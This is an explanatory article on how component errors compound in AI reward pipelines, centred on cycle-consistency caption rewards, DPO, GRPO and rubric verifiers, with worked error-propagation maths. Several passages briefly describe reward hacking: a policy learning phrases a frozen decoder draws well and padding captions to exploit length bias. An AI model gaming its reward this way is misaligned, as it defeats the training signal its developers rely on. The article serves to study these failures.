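# How errors compound in reward pipelines built from chains of frozen models

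## What is a reward built from a chain of frozen models?

Most language and image models go through a late stage of training that depends on judgements of quality. The model produces several outputs, a judge scores them, and an update makes outputs like the better ones more probable. The score is the reward. A judge may instead compare two outputs for the same input and label one as better, which yields a preference pair. The judges in early systems were people, but people are slow and expensive, so researchers now take many of these judgements from other models.

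Some judgements need more than one model. A chain is two or more models run in sequence, whose final output serves as a reward or a preference label. Each model or metric in the chain is a component, and a component is frozen if its weights stay fixed while its output serves as a training signal. Errors pass along the chain because each component works from the previous one's output, and the model in training receives only the final output.

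### Scoring a caption by redrawing the picture

To check a long caption against a photograph, a judge has to match sentences with objects, colours and positions. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, replaced this with an easier comparison between two pictures. An image generator draws a new picture from the caption alone, and a similarity metric compares it with the original. If the caption omits the red bus or invents a dog, the new picture should look different from the original. This approach is called cycle consistency because the content passes from image to text and back. A reconstruction reward is one that is high when the original input can be recovered from the candidate, here the caption.

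The construction starts from about 7,600 high-resolution images. Eleven captioning models, with 0.5 billion to 40 billion parameters, captioned each image. These models are the generators, which produce the candidates for comparison. Bahng and colleagues kept some older models that write short or hallucinated captions, since a model that learns from comparisons needs bad examples too. Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, then generated an image from each caption. It is the decoder, the frozen model that maps a candidate back to the form of the original input. DreamSim, a similarity metric modelled on human visual judgement, compared each generated image with the original.

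With x for the picture, y for a caption, G for the decoder and d_img for the similarity metric, the score of a caption is

s(x→y) = d_img(x, G(y)).

The letter d suggests a distance, but the quantity is a similarity, so higher is better. A comparison of two scores gives the label:

y_i is preferred to y_j if s(x→y_i) > s(x→y_j).

Bahng and colleagues' project page shows the full ranking of eleven captions for a picture of a snowy town square. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. The caption "a snowy street with people walking" ranked fourth at 0.59, ahead of much longer descriptions from far larger models. The difference between two candidates' scores is the margin. Many margins here are tiny, and the third and fourth captions' scores are equal to two decimal places. Under the rule, the higher-scoring caption still wins unless the scores are exactly equal.

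The same construction runs in reverse for image generation. Now the input is a text prompt y and the candidates are pictures. Four text-to-image models with three random seeds each gave twelve pictures per prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a vision-language model, described every picture, and the text-similarity model SBERT compared the description with the prompt:

s(y→x) = d_text(y, F(x)),

where F is the frozen captioning model. For a prompt about a small wooden dock, the twelve scores ran from 0.81 down to 0.65. Some models hold two jobs in this design. Stable Diffusion 3 is the decoder for captions and also one of the four competitors when pictures are the candidates, and LLaVA-1.5-13B likewise appears on both sides.

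Eleven captions per picture make 55 possible pairs, or roughly 418,000 in all, and twelve pictures per prompt make 66, or roughly 502,000 in all. The dataset holds 398,000 caption pairs and 468,000 picture pairs. To clean the data for training, Bahng and colleagues removed duplicate captions, pairs with a margin below 0.005, and pairs whose winner scored under 0.7 on DreamSim or 0.4 on SBERT. On the project page's scoring scale, the 0.7 cut would discard the snowy square altogether.

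Neither formula depends on where the candidate came from. The scores therefore apply to any image and any text, including a human-written caption, which makes them usable as a general reward.

### What developers do with the labels

Running the chain for every new caption means generating a picture every time, which is slow, and many such chains do not let gradients through. One remedy is a reward model: a single network that learns from the preference pairs and afterwards scores candidates directly. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. Each candidate has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers candidate i to candidate j is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises

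L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with y_w for the candidate labelled better and y_l for the other. If the reward model puts the labelled winner 2 points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and the update pushes hard towards the labelled order. The chain's margin appears nowhere in this formula. A pair that DreamSim separated by 0.13 and a pair that it separated by 0.006 carry equal weight, although the second is much easier for a small mistake to reverse. Bahng and colleagues trained one reward model on caption pairs, one on picture pairs and one on both, adding the two losses with equal weight.

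A developer can also skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual training objective, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best possible model under that objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for r expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a normalising term that depends only on the input. The term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two candidates for the same input, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

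L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model π on this loss without sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the labelled winner relative to the loser, and the update is largest where the model's implied ranking disagrees most with the label. This is sensible when the labels are right, but a flip, meaning a preference pair that the chain orders the wrong way round, causes the largest update when the model had the order right. Bahng and colleagues used DPO to train the vision-language model Qwen-VL-Chat on their caption pairs, and a version of DPO for diffusion models to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their picture pairs.

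Reinforcement learning puts the chain inside the training loop. The model in training, called the policy, writes new candidates at each step and the chain scores them on the spot. Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, did this with the reconstruction score itself. Their policy wrote eight captions per image, Stable Diffusion 3 redrew the image from each, and DreamSim supplied a reward R_i for each redrawing. They trained with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which turns rewards into advantages by comparing each candidate with its group:

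A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

Training changes only the captioner's weights, making captions with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes moderate.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in reward can produce the same advantages as large ones. Rewards of 0.64, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52 have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the advantages are roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Rewards of 0.586, 0.582, 0.578 and 0.574 give exactly the same advantages. When eight captions are almost equally good, GRPO therefore amplifies the small differences between their scores, which may be little more than noise from the decoder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that a variant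 called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Krestenitis and colleagues kept it, but fixed the image generator's random seed for each image to reduce the noise.

The least compute-intensive way to use a reward is best-of-n selection, which changes no weights. A model generates n candidates, and a developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Bahng and colleagues used their trained reward model to choose from 250 captions per image and 100 pictures per prompt. Because the developer keeps only the top candidate, a single bad caption spoils the result if it mistakenly gets the highest score.

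### Reconstruction chains and rubric chains

The image-caption chain is one of a family of reconstruction chains, which all test whether a candidate preserves the information in the input. Redrawing is only one way to test this. *CapRL++* (2026) includes a reward for image generators in which a vision-language model sees the generated picture but not the prompt, and answers multiple-choice questions based on the prompt. The reward is the share of correct answers. In *Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026), the candidate is a caption for one region of a picture. The model tries several times to locate the region from the caption, and the reward is the average overlap between the located regions and the true one.

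In the other family, one language model writes checks and another applies them. Such chains serve open-ended requests, where no answer key exists and there is nothing to reconstruct. One model reads a prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a response to that prompt. Lambert reproduces an instruction that requests 7 to 20 criteria for a science question, each with a weight. A verifier, meaning a model or program that accepts or rejects an answer or a single criterion, then goes through the list. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common form, the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response satisfies:

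R = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. A response that meets the criteria with weights 5 and 1 but misses one with weight 3 earns 6/9, or about 0.67.

The families differ in the order of their steps and in where errors enter. A decoder processes each candidate separately, so it can fail on one caption and succeed on the next. A rubric is usually finished before any response exists, so a criterion its writer left out is missing for every response to that prompt, however accurate the verifier is.

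### Why people build them

The most obvious reason to use models instead of human labellers is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a frontier model costs less than a cent. At a dollar or more each, human labels for the 866,000 pairs in Bahng and colleagues' dataset would have cost at least $866,000. Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of human choices between generated pictures, is nearly as large, with 851,000 pairs, but its prompts average 24 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 55 in the chain-labelled data. Long texts make human comparison laborious, and they also provide the most detail for redrawing a picture. A single proprietary model could do the labelling instead, though Bahng and colleagues object that such models are costly, closed and subject to rate limits.

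Krestenitis and colleagues needed even less material, using only raw images without captions or stored preferences. However, their training runs took 270 to 430 GPU-hours for models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The chain removed the need for people to label pairs for this task, but human judgement had already gone into its components, most directly into DreamSim, whose developers fitted it to people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

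### What freezing does and does not guarantee

A frozen component returns the same output for the same input and random seed throughout training, so scores from different stages are comparable. Freezing also removes one way for the reward to become meaningless. If the captioner and decoder both trained on the same score, they could drift together towards a private code, with captions that only this decoder can turn back into the picture. Some recent systems accept that risk so that the decoder can improve. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) and *Actor as Its Own Critic* both update captioning and localisation together during training, so the scoring side of the chain changes with the policy.

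Freezing a component neither makes it accurate nor keeps its error rate constant. The error rate depends on the outputs the component judges, and those change as the policy trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, whose wrong answers were harder to tell from right ones. A policy can also adapt to a frozen decoder, which cannot adapt in return, by learning which phrases the decoder happens to draw well. An accuracy figure measured before training therefore describes the chain only on the old outputs.

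### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A chain can fail to compute its intended score, or it can compute that score perfectly when people want something else. These problems need largely different remedies. For example, a better decoder helps with the first but may not help with the second.

For the caption chain, Bahng and colleagues idealise the intended score as log p_G(x|y), the log-probability that decoder G produces the original picture x when given the caption y. In practice, the chain roughly approximates this by drawing one picture and measuring its similarity to x. Even the ideal score depends on what G can draw. If G cannot draw legible shop signs, it will assign a low probability to any photograph of a shop sign, even when the caption quotes the sign exactly, and this definition does not treat the low score as an error. The more useful standard is how much of the picture a competent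 reader could recover from the caption. By that standard, the decoder's weakness counts as an error in computing the score.

Even a perfect score of that kind would leave out things people value. Bahng and colleagues acknowledge that cycle consistency mainly measures preserved information, while aesthetics and style also shape human preferences. They write that their aim is "not to mimic" those preferences but to learn how well image and text match. A disagreement between their reward and a human rater may therefore mean that the redrawing failed or that the rater likes short captions.

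The same split appears in rubric chains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates verifier failure from limits in the rubric's design. In verifier failure, the training verifier credits criteria that stronger reference verifiers reject. When the rubric's design is the problem, even strong verifiers using the rubric favour responses that judges without it rate worse overall. Replacing the verifier addresses only verifier failure.

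### Random and systematic error

Errors also differ in whether a policy can learn them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in verifiers that return 0 or 1. The probability of a random error can depend on whether the output is correct, but on nothing else about the input or output. A systematic error depends on other features of the input or output, so it recurs wherever those features do. Random error rates stay constant during training, while systematic error rates can rise or fall because the policy can learn to produce or avoid those features.

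A verifier that rejects one correct answer in five by pure chance makes random errors. The closest equivalent in the caption chain is the decoder's starting noise. Stable Diffusion 3 draws a different picture from the same caption with each random seed, and an unlucky draw can reverse a close comparison. The equivalence is not exact, because close pairs are reversed more often than clear ones. Averaging over several pictures of the same caption reduces this noise, and Bahng and colleagues found that the benefit tapers off at about five. Any error that remains after that comes from sources other than the seed.

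Caption length can cause systematic error. Bahng and colleagues had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at lengths from 5 to 100 words, then scored the 11,241 resulting image-caption pairs. Their reward model trained on caption pairs tended to score longer captions higher, as did the one trained on both kinds of pair. Some of this difference is justified, because a longer caption can hold more true detail. But it is an error for the score to rise with words that add nothing, and a policy can learn to add such words.

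Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. If a developer collects another million labels from the same chain, much of the random error will average out, but the labels will repeat the systematic error wherever its trigger occurs, and a reward model trained on them will learn that error more precisely.

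## How does a component's mistake become a wrong preference?

A preference label depends only on which of two scores is higher. To see when a mistake matters, write each candidate's score as the score it deserves plus an error:

s_i = s*_i + e_i.

For a caption, the deserved score s* reflects how much of the picture a competent reader could recover from the text. If candidate 1 is truly the better one, the chain still orders the pair wrongly whenever

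e_2 − e_1 > s*_1 − s*_2.

The right side is the true margin. If the chain scores both captions 0.10 too low, the left side is zero and the label is correct. If it scores the better caption 0.15 too low and the worse one 0.10 too low, it flips the label on every pair with a true margin under 0.05. A small difference between the two errors can therefore reverse close pairs like those in the snowy-square ranking, even though a large error shared equally by both captions is harmless.

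### Errors that cancel

Bahng and colleagues show two pictures generated from a prompt about a ruined amphitheatre with stone seats, along with descriptions of them written by the frozen captioner, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Both descriptions mention benches "placed around". The word "benches" isn't in the prompt, so it probably lowers the text similarity a little, but it does so for both pictures and their ranking stays the same.

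Krestenitis and colleagues fix the random seed for each image, which relies on the same principle. The image generator starts from the same noise for all eight captions of an image. If that noise changes the rewards of all eight redrawings by the same amount, the change disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The noise cancels only partly, because it can affect some captions' redrawings differently from others.

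The same weak component can also affect two captions differently. If the decoder cannot draw shop signs, a caption that quotes one gets less credit than it deserves, while a caption that leaves the sign out is not penalized.

An error that lowers both captions' scores equally can still affect the data if the developer also applies an absolute threshold, such as Bahng and colleagues' minimum of 0.7 for the winning caption. If the error lowers two scores from 0.75 and 0.72 to 0.65 and 0.62, it doesn't change their order, but the threshold removes the pair from the training set. Pictures that the decoder draws badly are then underrepresented, although none of their labels was wrong.

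### When the decoder invents something or draws it wrongly

One of the failure cases that Bahng and colleagues publish compares two pictures generated from a prompt for an abandoned building on a riverbank, with a dock, snow-covered cliffs, a metal bridge and a waterfall. LLaVA's description of the losing picture included a large waterfall, a bridge and a building, as the prompt requests, but it also included the sentence "There are several people in the scene". The prompt doesn't mention people. Bahng and colleagues judge the losing picture faithful to the prompt and attribute its loss to the hallucinated description.

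LLaVA's error adds a few words to the description about people who aren't in the picture. SBERT turns the whole description into a single vector, so these words move it away from the prompt's vector and lower the similarity. The final score doesn't distinguish people in the picture from people who are only in the description, so it penalizes the picture for the captioner's mistake. Most of the penalty would have cancelled if LLaVA had added nonexistent people to both descriptions. If some visual feature tends to trigger this error, every picture with that feature is at the same disadvantage, and the error is systematic.

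When captions are the candidates, the decoder is an image generator, and its mistakes tend to lower the score of the more detailed caption. In another published failure, the pipeline ranked "Broccoli soup" above "Two bowls of soup with broccoli and a spoon on a napkin". Bahng and colleagues attribute this to an image generation error. The generator can get the number of bowls, the spoon or the napkin wrong when it renders the longer caption, and the shorter caption includes none of these details.

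Some true details even make the redrawing worse. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross et al., 2025) tested four text-to-image models with prompts that either named an attribute of an object or left it out. LDM3.5L, a relative of the Stable Diffusion 3 model in the caption chain, drew birds with closed wings when the prompt mentioned only a bird, but struggled to do so when the prompt requested closed wings. All four models put pillows and blankets on beds that the prompt described as having none. A caption that correctly reports a bed without pillows could therefore score below one that doesn't mention pillows.

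### When the decoder fills in what the text leaves out

No caption specifies every property of a picture, so the decoder has to fill in whatever is missing, such as the pose, material, viewpoint or background. Teotia and colleagues measured these defaults for 30 kinds of everyday object. They removed visual attributes from ordinary captions, generated images from the stripped captions, and had a vision-language model score how strongly each image showed each attribute. An attribute's default score is its average score minus the average for the alternatives, so a high default score for "wooden" means that tables usually come out wooden when the caption doesn't mention a material.

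All four models defaulted to passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds, although some could draw military aeroplanes, glass tables and flying birds on request. For one model whose training images were available, the attribute scores of its training images and generated images correlated at 0.85. Such defaults are systematic errors that come mostly from the decoder's training data.

When a caption is vague, the image generator fills in missing details with its defaults, and the caption gets credit for details it does not contain. If the photograph shows a wooden table, "a table in a living room" probably produces a wooden table anyway, and the caption scores about as well as one that names the material. If the table is glass, the same omission lowers the score much more. The penalty for leaving something out thus depends on how typical the photograph is. When the scene is typical,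 a small mistake in drawing the more specific caption can be enough to make the vague one preferred.

Bahng and colleagues give an example in which the decoder follows the text, but its default leads to a wrong preference. The chain had to choose whether a photograph of a red bird or one of a blue bird better matched the caption "a red bird is next to a blue berry". The decoder drew a red bird, as requested, but in a typical pose at the centre of the frame. The photograph of the blue bird happened to have a similar structure, and the similarity metric scored it 0.27, against 0.17 for the red bird. That margin of 0.10 is twenty times the minimum that Bahng and colleagues require in their training data, so even a wide margin does not guarantee a correct label.

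In the dataset's usual caption pairs, one photograph has two captions. This example had one caption and one redrawing, so both candidate photographs shared any error the decoder made. A shared error cancels only if it affects both final scores equally. This one did not, because the metric compared the redrawing with each photograph, and the default pose resembled only one of them.

Bahng and colleagues' trained reward model chose the red bird correctly. They credit the rich descriptions in its training data, from which it learned what a matching image and text look like. Another plausible reason is that a chance resemblance between a default pose and one photograph forms no pattern across thousands of pairs, so a reward model has little to learn from it. A reward model could still learn the wooden-table default, because that does form a pattern.

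A better decoder does not necessarily have weaker defaults. In Teotia and colleagues' tests, the score for variety under unspecific prompts fell from 0.815 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.785 for one with 12 billion, while the larger models were better at drawing requested attributes. Stronger guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, also reduced variety and improved the drawing of requested attributes in the one model they tested it on. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) predicts that newer models will produce fewer default images as their vocabulary grows, but it is mainly about what models draw for words they have not learned. A model can learn more words and still draw a wooden table whenever the prompt doesn't specify a material. The paper also proposes that each model version has its own set of default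 images. If so, replacing the decoder changes which vague captions get undeserved credit but may not reduce their number.

### When the text exceeds the decoder's capacity

Bahng and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3 accepts 77 tokens of text. If the decoder drops everything after that point, then for a longer caption y

s(x→y) = s(x→y_1…77),

where y_1…77 is its first 77 tokens. A correct detail at token 90 earns nothing, and an invented detail at token 90 costs nothing. Two captions that differ only after the limit produce the same picture if the seed is the same. With different seeds, their order is a matter of luck.

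The token limit becomes a preference when captions order their content differently. One caption might spend its first 80 tokens on the mood and setting of a street and then list the shops, the bicycles and a red van, while another lists the same objects in 60 tokens and stops. A human reader gets at least as much from the first, but the decoder draws the van only for the second. Labels from many such pairs favour captions that put drawable content early and finish before the limit, even though no component was designed to judge length or order.

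Bahng and colleagues avoided overlong captions by stopping every generator at 77 tokens, so some captions in their data break off mid-sentence. One caption of a rainy street ends with two people "each holding an umbrella—one black and one". The decoder can process whatever remains, but the training pairs contain no long, complete descriptions. A reward model trained on them therefore has no direct evidence about whether a correct sentence at token 150 improves a caption.

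Krestenitis and colleagues worked with much longer captions. On one benchmark, their four trained models averaged between 180 and 385 tokens per caption. If the 77-token limit applied to such captions, roughly 57% to 80% of each would have no effect on the redrawing. The true share may differ, since models count tokens differently and the same generator can run with different text encoders. The later discussion of bounds covers the minimum harm from a text limit.

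### When the similarity metric weighs features unevenly

Even when a redrawing is faithful, the metric still has to score it. Bahng and colleagues, citing DreamSim's developers, write that the metric often favours images with similar foregrounds over images with similar backgrounds.

Evidence from DreamSim's developers suggests that the metric responds more to foreground objects than to backgrounds. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used sets of three images, in which the metric decides which of two is closer to a reference. They replaced either the foreground or the background with random noise, and replacing the foreground changed more of the metric's decisions. In a second test, on 10,000 random sets of photographs, DreamSim's decisions followed the area occupied by countable objects more closely than other metrics' decisions did. The older metrics LPIPS and DISTS were more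 sensitive to categories such as sky and road. Of all the categories, the presence of people matched DreamSim's decisions best.

It is less clear whether this foreground weighting is a bias. Fu and colleagues state that the noise test was not a comparison with human judgements, and people may also look mainly at the foreground. The weighting may be right for judging whether two pictures look alike at a glance. But when it is used to judge captions, a mistake about the pavement lowers the score less than an equally serious mistake about the pedestrian. A caption that is right about the person and wrong about the surroundings can therefore score higher than one with the opposite faults, regardless of which one the user needs.

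In the same experiments, flipping the reference image left to right affected DreamSim's decisions less than any other change tested. A caption that consistently swaps left and right may therefore lose little reward, even though the error would matter to someone using the description to find a door.

Fu and colleagues also fitted and tested the metric on sets of images for which every retained human vote agreed. This kept the data clean but removed the cases on which people disagree. Two good captions of one photograph often lead to redrawings that differ from the original in different ways, for example one in colour and the other in layout, and unanimous human judgements are least useful for comparing such redrawings.

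When the candidates are pictures, SBERT compares LLaVA's description of each one with the prompt. Bahng and colleagues describe SBERT as sensitive to the style of a text, without giving an example. Much of this sensitivity should cancel out, because the prompts are compact summaries and LLaVA tends to begin with "The image features" for every candidate. Style can flip a label only when it varies with the picture, for instance if LLaVA describes one scene in plain phrases close to the prompt's wording and another in sentences about its serene atmosphere.

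### What the ideal score would measure

All these mechanisms involve a gap between the chain's score and an intended score. For a caption y of a picture x, Bahng and colleagues take the intended score to be log p_G(x|y), the log-probability that the model G produces x from y. For a picture x made from a prompt y, it is log p_F(y|x), the log-probability that the captioner F produces y from x.

They then suppose that both models sample from one underlying distribution p of images and texts. The subscripts disappear, and the two scores add up to

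log p(x|y) + log p(y|x) = log [ p(x,y)² / (p(x) p(y)) ] = log p(x,y) + PMI(x,y).

The last term is pointwise mutual information, PMI(x,y) = log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]. It is zero when a picture and a text occur together as often as they would by chance, and high when each makes the other much more likely. The sum is therefore higher for pairings that are both probable and informative.

An invented example shows how the two terms can differ. Suppose a picture has probability 0.01. A vague caption has probability 0.2 overall and a joint probability of 0.004 with the picture. A specific caption has probability 0.005 overall and a joint probability of 0.002 with the picture.

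| | log p(x,y) | PMI | Sum | p(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague caption | −5.52 | 0.69 | −4.83 | 0.02 |
| Specific caption | −6.21 | 3.69 | −2.53 | 0.40 |

The vague caption is the more probable companion of the picture, but the specific one is far more informative and wins on the sum.

The labels in the dataset do not use this sum. The label for a caption pair depends only on log p(x|y), which equals PMI(x,y) + log p(x). Both captions belong to the same picture, so log p(x) cancels. An ideal chain would thus rank captions by how informative they are about the picture, without favoring probable pairings.

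The assumption of a single distribution is strong. Bahng and colleagues suggest that it may hold if the two models train on the same data, or on enough examples to learn the same distributions, but Stable Diffusion 3 and LLaVA came from different developers and different training sets. Under a shared p, the ratio p(x|y)/p(y|x) always equals p(x)/p(y), a factor that depends only on the picture divided by one that depends only on the text. Nothing about training two models separately makes them satisfy this exactly. When they don't, no joint distribution fits both, and the sum of their scores can no longer be interpreted as probability plus mutual information.

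Agreement between the models would not be enough either. If both had learned that tables are almost always wooden, the derivation would hold perfectly for a world in which tables are almost always wooden. For labels to be right about actual photographs, the decoder's distribution has to match the world's, or at least to miss it equally for both candidates. The decoder's score splits into

log p_G(x|y) = log p(x|y) + log [ p_G(x|y) / p(x|y) ],

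and the second term is the error e from the start of this section. Suppose the picture in the example happens to be the decoder's default for the vague caption, so that p_G is 0.10 instead of 0.02. Suppose also that the decoder usually bungles one detail of the specific caption, so that p_G is 0.08 instead of 0.40. The errors are about +1.61 and −1.61. Their difference of 3.22 exceeds the true margin of 3.00, and the vague caption wins.

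Approximating this probability with a single drawing adds further errors, as in the red bird example. A decoder that reliably draws red birds when asked would presumably give the photograph of a blue bird a very low probability under that caption. The ideal score would then have labelled the pair correctly, and the mistake came from scoring by overall resemblance to a single drawing.

### What a perfect chain would still miss

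Suppose the decoder matched the world exactly and the chain could compute log p(x|y) directly. Adding a true detail f to a caption would raise its score only if the detail made the picture more likely, that is, if p(x|y,f) > p(x|y). Once a caption has described two mushrooms as red with white spots, a warning that they are poisonous does little to narrow down the picture, but a person gathering mushrooms would still prefer the caption that includes it.

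The training instruction that Krestenitis and colleagues gave their captioners has the same emphasis. It specifies a caption that a text-to-image model could use to recreate the image, and it lists objects, colours, poses, lighting, camera angle and visible text. These details are sensible to request when the caption is for a decoder, but the list omits why a scene matters and what a blind user needs to know first.

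Tone doesn't affect the ideal score, for a similar reason. If a respectful caption and a flippant one convey the same facts about a funeral, they get the same score. So do a well-written paragraph and a list of keywords with the same content, as long as the perfect decoder can interpret both.

A clumsily composed picture scores as well as a beautiful one if the prompt can be recovered equally well from both. Bahng and colleagues found a related insensitivity when they shrank generated pictures from 512 pixels a side to 256 and then to 128. Their trained reward models' scores generally did not change, and dropped steeply only between 64 and 16 pixels. This is partly because the models resize every picture before scoring it. Metrics trained on human preferences behaved the same way. The training prompts were also summaries of natural photographs, whereas the users who wrote the prompts in human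 preference datasets often ask for artwork, where a viewer may care more about how the picture looks than about whether every object is present.

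## Do errors add up, multiply or cancel along the chain?

How errors combine depends on what one component passes to the next. Some chains pass on only a yes-or-no verdict, so every mistake reverses it. The redrawing chain passes on pictures and ends in a score, so its mistakes vary in size. The simplest analyses of both cases assume that components err independently, but real models often make the same mistakes, which changes the results considerably.

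### When each stage reads only the previous verdict

Suppose one model judges whether an answer is correct, a second condenses the judgement into a one-line summary, and a third reads only the summary and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. For stage i, let t_i be the probability that it passes on a yes after receiving a yes, and f_i the probability that it passes on a yes after receiving a no. The first stage receives the answer itself, so t_1 and f_1 are its rates of accepting correct and incorrect answers. Youden's J is the difference:

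J_i = t_i − f_i.

A perfect stage has J = 1. A stage with J = 0 outputs yes equally often whether it receives a yes or a no, and a stage with a negative J outputs yes more often when it receives a no.

After two stages, a correct answer can end with a yes in two ways. Either both stages pass on a yes, or the first wrongly passes on a no and the second reverses it. The probability is

T = t_1 t_2 + (1 − t_1) f_2 = f_2 + J_2 t_1.

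For an incorrect answer, the same reasoning gives F = f_2 + J_2 f_1. Subtracting the two leaves J_2(t_1 − f_1), which is J_1 J_2. A third stage can treat the first two as a single stage, so

J = J_1 · J_2 · J_3.

For example, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has J = 0.65. If the next stage keeps 90% of yeses and turns 20% of noes into yeses, its J is 0.70. Together they accept 86.5% of correct answers and 41% of incorrect ones, so J falls to 0.455. A single stage with J = 0 makes the whole chain uninformative, however good the others are. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sign of J also matters for training, as a later section explains.

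If each stage errs equally often in both directions, at a rate e_i, then J_i = 1 − 2e_i and the error rate e of the whole chain satisfies

1 − 2e = (1 − 2e_1)(1 − 2e_2)(1 − 2e_3).

Three stages with 10% error give 1 − 2e = 0.8³ = 0.512, so the chain is wrong 24.4% of the time. Adding the three rates would give 30%. The gap comes from verdicts that flip twice:

| Stages that err | Probability | Final verdict |
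|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | Right |
| One | 24.3% | Wrong |
| Two | 2.7% | Right |
| Three | 0.1% | Wrong |

Adding the rates counts each two-flip case twice, even though the second flip undoes the first and makes the verdict right again. It also counts each three-flip case three times.

Even though some errors cancel, a long chain becomes unreliable. An EPFL exercise gives the error rate of a chain of n identical stages as ½(1 − (1 − 2p)^n), where p is the error rate of each stage. If p is 10%, a ten-stage chain is wrong 44.6% of the time, almost as often as a coin toss. Communication engineers studied such chains long before language models existed, for example in Silverman's *On binary channels and their cascades*. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derives a limit on how much information gets through. A stage with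 10% error in both directions passes on at most 64% of the information its input carries about the right answer, and a later stage that sees only the verdict cannot recover the rest. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, knowing whether an answer is correct amounts to one bit of information, and about 0.20 bits remain after three such stages.

A second error cancels the first here only because a verdict has two values. When a component passes on something with more possible values, a second error rarely restores the correct one. If a caption turns two bowls into three, the decoder might draw three or four, but it is unlikely to draw two. Suppose there are ten possible values and an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones. Three stages with 10% error each then give a wrong result 26.8% of the time, close to the 27.1% probability that at least one stage errs.

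*Odds Law* (2026) assumes that errors never cancel, so the output is right only if every stage is right. The failure rate then lies between the largest single error rate and the sum of all the error rates, even if the stages' errors are correlated. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) also assumes independent errors, which gives a failure rate of 1 − (1 − p)^k for a sequence of k medical judges that each have error rate p. It recommends at most three stages. For pure yes/no chains, this formula slightly overestimates the failure rate because it counts two flips as a failure, although they cancel.

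In working pipelines, later stages repair some early faults but usually not most of them. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) describes language-model pipelines in which each later stage saw only its predecessor's output. After a single fault at the first stage, the pipelines kept 23% to 67% of their fault-free accuracy, depending on the model. These pipelines solved tasks rather than producing rewards, but a reward chain has the same difficulty if its later components cannot see the original input.

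### When the chain ends in a score

For two captions of one photograph, write the margin that the chain observes as

observed margin = m + b + ε.

Here m is the true margin, b is a bias that recurs for pairs of this kind, and ε is scatter, which varies around zero. If the scatter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chain flips the pair with probability

Φ(−(m + b)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

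Biases from different components add with their signs, so they can reinforce or offset each other. For independent sources of scatter, the squares add, so the larger source dominates. If the decoder contributes scatter of 0.04 to the margin and the metric contributes 0.02, the total is √(0.04² + 0.02²), or about 0.045, rather than the plain sum of 0.06.

Suppose also that the true margin is 0.03, and that the metric's scatter is fixed for each pair, so a new redrawing changes only the decoder's part. Averaging five redrawings divides the decoder's variance by five, and σ falls to √(0.04²/5 + 0.02²), or about 0.027. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real chain:

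| Flip rate | One redrawing | Five redrawings averaged | Unlimited redrawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Bias of −0.05 | 67% | 77% | 84% |

Without bias, averaging roughly halves the flip rate but can't bring it to zero, because the metric's fixed scatter remains. With a bias of −0.05, the expected margin is −0.02 and the chain usually prefers the worse caption. Scatter sometimes reverses that preference by chance, and averaging removes most of these reversals, so the chain prefers the worse caption more often.

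Averaging does this harm only where the bias exceeds the true margin. With the same bias and a true margin of 0.10, averaging five redrawings lowers the flip rate from 13% to 3%. A developer who averages over seeds, as in the experiment in the next section, could see overall accuracy rise while the close, biased pairs become more consistently wrong. If the decoder's bias is −0.05 and the metric's is +0.02, they sum to −0.03 and cancel a true margin of 0.03, so the flip rate stays at 50% however many pictures the decoder draws.

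Whether an error counts as scatter or bias also depends on what the developer averages over. In the red bird example, more redrawings of the same photograph would probably repeat the default pose that misled the chain, but the pose's effect should average out over many photographs.

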